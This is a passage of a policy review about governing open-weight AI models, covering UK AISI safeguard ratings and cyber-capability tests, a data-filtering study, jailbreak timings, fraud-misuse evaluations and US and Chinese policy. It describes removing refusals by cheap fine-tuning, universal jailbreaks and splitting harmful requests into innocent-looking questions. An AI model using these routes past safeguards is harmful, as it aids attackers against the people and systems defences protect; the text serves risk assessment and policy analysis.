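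SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by a European standards project in China, describes a non-binding framework with five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious. The level depends on where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely they use it, but not on whether outsiders can download the weights. The framework may matter more than its legal status suggests. Within four months of releasing the first version, the standards committee had drafted a plan for turning it into technical standards, and ten days after releasing the second, it invited organizations to help write a standard for grading risks. Sheehan and Singer still judge that China gives development more weight than risk in practice, and that control of political content has been the main motive for its binding AI rules.

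### Britain's list of safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, focused on how developers could make open-weight releases safer. In its 2025 post *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, AISI acknowledged that open release has benefits and cannot be undone, then rated the available safeguards based on its researchers' best guesses.

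Many safeguards for open-weight models do little against a determined attacker. A developer can publish a content filter with the weights, but users can switch it off. Hidden marks in the weights may help investigators identify a model, but people can remove them with some effort. Special fine-tuning can make refusals harder to undo, but attackers could still defeat existing methods in minutes with a few dozen training examples. These measures help honest companies and may stop unskilled users.

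AISI considered two techniques especially important. The first is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, as the Chinese framework also recommended. The second is to audit the model before release, with full access to it. Testers who can only send questions to a model may miss what it could do after modification, so AISI recommended fine-tuning it as an attacker would and measuring the worst result. This would fill a gap in the CAISI comparison by measuring what a model can do once its refusals are gone.

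AISI also listed releasing a model in stages, giving access only to identified users, and not publishing the weights at all. It presented these as choices for developers, not as rules the government should impose.

### Training a model without dangerous knowledge

AISI tested data filtering with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that had never learned certain biology would be harder to make dangerous than one that had learned it and then been trained not to reveal it.

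The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. They listed key terms from 24,453 biology documents that could be relevant to weapons. Their stronger filter dropped any document containing at least two of these terms, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage and 9% in a shorter final stage. A gentler version of the filter used a second program in the final stage to check the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

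The researchers measured the result with questions from WMDP-Bio, a public test of harmless knowledge related to biological threats. Models can do well on such tests without knowing the biology. Always choosing the longest of the four answers on WMDP-Bio gives a score of 46%, so the researchers removed questions that models could guess from the answer choices. They also tried a version in which the model never saw the choices side by side, and the filtered models scored about as well as chance on it. Filtering caused no noticeable loss of knowledge in unrelated subjects.

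They then tried to teach the models the missing biology by fine-tuning them on the same 24,453 documents for up to 10,000 steps (small updates to the weights) and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted substantially throughout, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. The researchers reported a more than tenfold improvement over existing methods. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid "circuit breaking", a competing method that disrupts a trained model's processing of dangerous subjects.

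The attack took 17 hours on two advanced chips. At around $3 per chip-hour, that would cost about $100, less than Gade and colleagues spent to remove Llama 2's refusals. An attacker could afford to continue well past 10,000 steps. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that good training material would be harder to get than computing power. The WMDP documents and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material might require rarer expertise. The researchers did not test how much of this material an attacker would need.

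A more basic limit is that a model can use information from its prompt that was missing from its training data. When the researchers put a relevant scientific abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood both fine-tuning and a supplied document. The researchers point out that the model may add little if an attacker can easily find the document and read it directly. That is a reasonable answer for simple facts, but it is less convincing for a capable model that can combine many documents, explain them and correct a user's mistakes.

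The experiment also used small models that were weaker than other open models of their size, and it tested factual knowledge rather than practical help with a weapon. The results are promising for biology, where the dangerous facts may come from a small share of the training data. There is less reason to expect the same success with cyberattacks, because finding software flaws depends heavily on general programming skill, which developers want their models to have.

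### A lag of four to eight months

In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public overview of two years of testing. Using outside data, AISI estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by four to eight months. The four-month figure came from an index of mostly standard tests by the company Artificial Analysis. The eight-month figure, an upper bound, came from the research group METR, which measures how long a task a model can complete. To explain the difference, AISI suggested that developers of open models might be training more heavily for well-known tests, or that their models might struggle more with long tasks. If so, the longer lag is the better guide to uses such as cyberattacks, which require many steps. In April 2026, CAISI estimated a similar lag of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

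NTIA's plan had relied on this lag for time to respond, and its report had taken nine months. An eight-month lag can still mean a substantial gap in capability, since AISI found that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete was doubling about every eight months. At that rate, an open model eight months behind could complete tasks about half as long. But open models would reach the closed model's current level before a government working at NTIA's pace had finished its advice.

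AISI also compared how long its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works for many harmful requests. They needed about 20 minutes for an open-weight model and about five hours for a well-defended closed model. But the advantage of closed models varied by type of request. On one model, finding an attack for biological requests took five hours, while finding one for other harmful requests took ten minutes. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but argued that strong defenses on the most capable models were still worthwhile because they gave society time to prepare before similar capabilities became cheap and widespread.

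The British government responded in its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) by promising further testing, cooperation with developers and security agencies, and regulation based on how people use AI instead of rigid general rules. It did not propose restrictions on open weights. Cooperation with developers of open-weight models has to happen before publication, but the government did not propose requiring them to submit their models for testing first.

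## 2026: stronger cyber capabilities lead to testing and partial controls

### How far open-weight models trail on cyberattacks

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones," AISI's simulation of an attack on a small company network. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both closed, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen in its tests. These jumps made it more urgent to know how soon anyone could download a model with the same ability.

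That July, AISI published its first estimate of how far open models trailed closed ones in cyberattack capability, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave open and closed models the same tasks, found the closed model that each open one roughly matched, and counted the months between their releases.

The first test had 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. A data analyst with little security training could do the easiest tasks, while the hardest needed an expert with ten or more years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both about four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

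The second test used cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model must carry out a long attack by itself. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the capability gap between open and closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months in its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025.

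The estimate fits the best open model better than it fits open models in general. On The Last Ones, V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the strongest closed models for hacking. AISI also considered its range results weaker evidence, because it had few ranges and a model might stall through poor planning rather than a lack of hacking skill. The evidence that the gap is narrowing is also thin, since it rests on two recent models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used the research group Epoch AI's own cyber index and put a later open model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind.

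AISI argued that the gap gives defenders time to prepare for the release of more capable open models. It said organizations with access to the best closed models can use them to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. NTIA had wanted to use that time to decide whether to restrict open models. AISI's approach requires no decision about publication, but defenders have to act within months.

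However, a gap measured this way only shows how open models compare with earlier closed models. GLM-5.2 matched models from February, before the jumps that Mythos and GPT-5.5 made in April, and AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat those jumps. Closed models have also improved since. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, the two OpenAI models solved AISI's hardest range in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards disabled. That range has stronger defenses than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in.

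### Testing Kimi K3 before its weights were public

AISI and CAISI had a chance to test one strong open model before anyone could download it. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 through its own service on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. CAISI (2026) released the agencies' joint assessment on July 23.

Besides The Last Ones, the agencies used ExploitBench, a public test built at Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript and measures how far the model gets toward a working attack. The average for the leading American models comes from Shen (2026), *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

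| Model | ExploitBench score | Average step reached on The Last Ones (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 24% | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 32% | 17 |
| Leading American models | 76% | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice on the target, the most serious outcome on ExploitBench. The leading American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. But Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of its ten attempts, about three months after Mythos first did it. The two most reliable closed models had succeeded in six and seven attempts out of ten. CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it initial access. Real networks may be harder, because The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

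Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks. The agencies had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so the table doesn't show what a customer could get those models to do. A criminal with an ordinary account would face filters and possible bans on the American models. The assessment doesn't show whether that criminal would get more help from Kimi K3 or from a stronger model that sometimes refuses, and that comparison is needed to judge marginal risk.

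The agencies gave no advice on whether Moonshot should publish. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the company later released the weights under a custom license.

### Fraud tests and removed safeguards

AISI's February 2026 study, *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, came closer to comparing the models as criminals would find them. Researchers ran more than 20,000 evaluations on 14 text-based models, simulating long conversations about romance scams, impersonating a chief executive and identity theft. The simulated users ranged from unskilled individuals to organized groups. Law-enforcement experts helped write the scoring rules. One score measured whether a criminal could use the answer directly, and the other measured whether the answer gathered information better than a basic web search.

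The researchers gave 88.5% of the answers low scores for direct usefulness and 67.5% low scores for information. Only 5% to 7% looked ready to use or showed specialist knowledge, and nearly all of those came from open-weight models with weakened or missing safeguards. People had already fine-tuned some of these models to remove refusals and posted them for anyone to download. Splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking questions got more help than asking openly, but the answers were still mostly poor.

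This study provides some of the best evidence in the British tests of the marginal risk from open weights, because it includes a web-search baseline and models with their refusals removed. It found a small added risk. AISI also concluded that safeguards mattered more than capability, since larger and newer models did not give more harmful help. But a model that refuses gets a low score however capable it is, so good safeguards can hide the effect of capability. The study also left out fake voices and video, and MLex's *UK testing finds text-based AI models offer little help for fraud, cybercrime* (2026) noted that it did not cover AI agents, which can carry out tasks as well as give advice.

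### What attackers use

By autumn, AI agents were a large part of the problem. On November 24, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organizations on defending their computer systems, reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) described attackers using "agentic offensive frameworks," programs that let a language model scan a network, try an attack, learn from the failure and try again. Security teams originally used these programs to test their own defenses. The most prominent was Artex, which the FBI said both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using.

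The NCSC attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers." The resellers sell unauthorized access to models' programming interfaces, so an attacker can use a closed model without an account in their own name. The NCSC did not say how many attacks used each kind of model.

Capability tests cannot fill that gap, because an attacker doesn't necessarily want the most capable model. The NCSC found that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, such as forgotten keys and unprotected interfaces, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. A cheap model that can run continuously may be more useful for exploiting such weaknesses than an expensive one that can find new flaws in Chrome. In AISI's July tests, on tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task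 at list prices and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, so an attacker could make about 45 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus.

Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argued that closed services had discouraged attackers because the developer kept logs that could later expose their methods and targets. GLM-5.2 removed that risk and could still carry out long tasks. Secrecy is a plausible reason to choose a weaker open model, but this argument about motives doesn't show how many attacks occurred. Resellers also weaken the argument because they put another layer between the attacker and the developer.

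An attacker has some reasons to prefer closed models. They are more capable and require no special hardware to use. The open-weight model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even at half a byte each its weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, far more than a home computer can hold in memory. Someone without a data center would have to rent one or use a hosting company, which might notice the abuse.

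The resellers matter as much as the open models in NTIA's marginal-risk test, because restricting open models removes only one of attackers' options if they can easily buy access to closed ones. But developers can shut down stolen or resold accounts when they find them, which is impossible with downloaded models. The NCSC's description shows that attackers use both routes, though it doesn't show how many attacks would have failed without open models.

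### The June 2026 executive order

The Trump administration responded to the new hacking abilities with a voluntary review, under an order the president signed on June 2. He had declined to sign a similar order less than two weeks earlier because he was concerned that it would slow innovation. The one substantive difference the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine found was that the signed order cut the government's early access to models from 90 days to 30.

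The order gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." Levi, Ridgway and colleagues write in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that the director of the National Security Agency decides which models reach that level. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release. The developer would next release the model to a limited group of "trusted partners" chosen with the government's help, such as operators of critical infrastructure.

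The president ruled out using the order to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for publication or other kinds of release. The order therefore gives officials no power to stop a developer from publishing weights, even if testing reveals a serious danger. Officials may still have some influence, since Levi and colleagues suggest that companies that do not take part could be at a disadvantage when competing for government contracts. Davis Wright Tremaine warned that a secret threshold would let officials widen or narrow the review without telling the public.

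For an open release, the timing is the most useful part. Suppose an American company gives the government a new model 30 days before it plans to publish the weights. If testers get enough access, they can run the kind of fine-tuning audit that AISI recommended in 2025. They can also use the model to look for flaws in widely used software. The order created a clearinghouse to check such flaws and distribute repairs, so some organizations could fix their systems before attackers had the model. If the test results were alarming, the company could delay publication or keep the model closed.

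The review cannot do much after that. Trusted partners can help with a closed model for months while the developer monitors their use and adjusts the safeguards, but with an open model all of this has to happen before publication. Thirty days is also much shorter than the four to seven months defenders would have if an open model merely caught up with an existing closed one.

If officials raise the threshold as the best closed models improve, open models may stay below it no matter how dangerous they become. The EU's rising standard has the same problem. If officials keep the threshold fixed, open models will eventually cross it. Because the threshold is classified, outsiders cannot tell which will happen. Chinese developers also have little reason to volunteer for the review.

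American companies meanwhile campaigned against restrictions. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter dated July 24, conceded that open weights carry real risks but opposed a ban. It argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outside researchers can find flaws in open models. More than 200 companies and organizations signed the letter, including Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, but Anthropic did not.

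The administration encouraged open models in its 2025 AI Action Plan but did not mention them in its August 2026 national security technology strategy. Stan (2026) pointed out in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that the strategy's lists were not meant to be complete and that a separate AI plan was still due. The omission is therefore weak evidence of a change in policy.

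### A proposal about Chinese models

In November, American officials were considering making companies state on their websites that they use Chinese AI models. The Treasury and the White House science office had discussed the proposal, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer-service agent. The proposal concerned open-weight models but had little to do with misuse. It was unclear whether it had much support or would lead to a formal rule.

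Its supporters wanted to discourage American companies from relying on Chinese technology. Officials also accused Chinese developers of copying American models by training on their outputs, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said in July that the government could impose sanctions for it. Officials had not yet restricted or punished Chinese AI companies.

Misuse depends on what someone can do with a model, and these concerns are about where it comes from. A criminal using Qwen to write malware would not disclose it, and Airbnb's disclosure would not make Qwen harder to download. The rule would also not cover an American open-weight model with the same abilities, which would be just as useful to the criminal. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the idea because he thought Chinese models carried risks even on a company's own machines. Like CAISI's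 tests of DeepSeek, his concern is a reason for companies to be careful, but it is not evidence about attackers.

### Why China had allowed open releases

China was also reconsidering its position. In early July, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options included barring public release, according to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

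On July 17, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source. In the same speech, he called for laws, monitoring and emergency-response systems to keep AI secure. Some observers took his support for open source as a decision in favor of open weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argued that Xi was endorsing both aims, as Chinese leaders usually do with development and security, and that the government had not yet decided how to balance them.

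Webster reasoned that Beijing could have stopped Chinese companies from publishing their models. Since it allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, officials evidently did not consider the risk unacceptable. Open models also had considerable benefits. They spread Chinese technology abroad, might bring customers to Chinese cloud companies, and put pressure on American developers' high prices. They also helped start-ups attract money and talent when a chip shortage made it hard for them to serve many users themselves.

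Webster thought the possibility of dissidents using open models to organize against the Communist Party was unlikely to cause a crackdown, because the government already checks identities and monitors communication online, and the strongest models can need hardware worth millions of dollars. He found it more plausible that officials would change their minds and act if open models became a serious cyber threat to China itself.

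These are informed hypotheses, based partly on conversations with Chinese and foreign experts. By allowing a release, Beijing showed that it tolerated the risk, but not that anyone had measured it. The July talks suggest that some officials were already less comfortable with the policy than the steady releases implied.

### China's draft export controls

On October 16, China's Commerce Ministry and Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft revision of the country's catalog of controlled technology exports. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. Companies may not export technologies in the catalog's prohibited category, and they need a license to export those in its restricted category.

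The ministries' prohibited category includes the core technology of large models trained on the country's most sensitive data, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The ban also covers AI agents that serve critical infrastructure, defense or central government work. An analyst quoted by the newspaper said that "important" large models would be in the restricted category. Such controls could protect Chinese secrets and commercial advantages even if the models posed no risk of misuse.

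But the Commerce Ministry also cited misuse. It said it wanted to prevent harm from systems that can write and modify malicious software by themselves and so threaten critical infrastructure, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). This went further than China's 2025 safety framework, which warned that criminals could retrain open models but proposed no control on releasing them.

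The draft controls cover deploying a model abroad if it contains restricted technology. They do not cover foreign customers' use of a model through a website, an app or a programming interface. They also exclude technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers, so companies could keep sharing whatever technology in DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 is already public. The ministry promised simplified licensing for other open-source exports.

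In one respect, the Chinese draft is the opposite of the American export rule of January 2025, which exempted published weights. Under the draft, a developer can sell online access without a license but may need one to send the weights abroad. The Chinese approach makes more sense for preventing misuse, because the developer can still monitor and block users of an online service.

Much depends on how the rules treat a model that nobody has released yet. Suppose a Chinese company has trained a model that can write and adapt malicious software, and wants to post its weights on Hugging Face, an American platform. Officials could treat the upload as an export that needs a license, or as the act that makes the technology public and therefore exempt. The promise of simplified licensing for open-source exports supports the first reading, since no license would be needed if every open release were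 automatically exempt. But a simplified license could mean anything from a short security review to a form that officials always approve.

A new version of an old model raises a similar problem, because the original weights may be public while the further training that made the model better at hacking is not. The ministries took comments on the draft until November 15, before issuing final rules. Exporters had to register certain technology transfers from the day the draft appeared.
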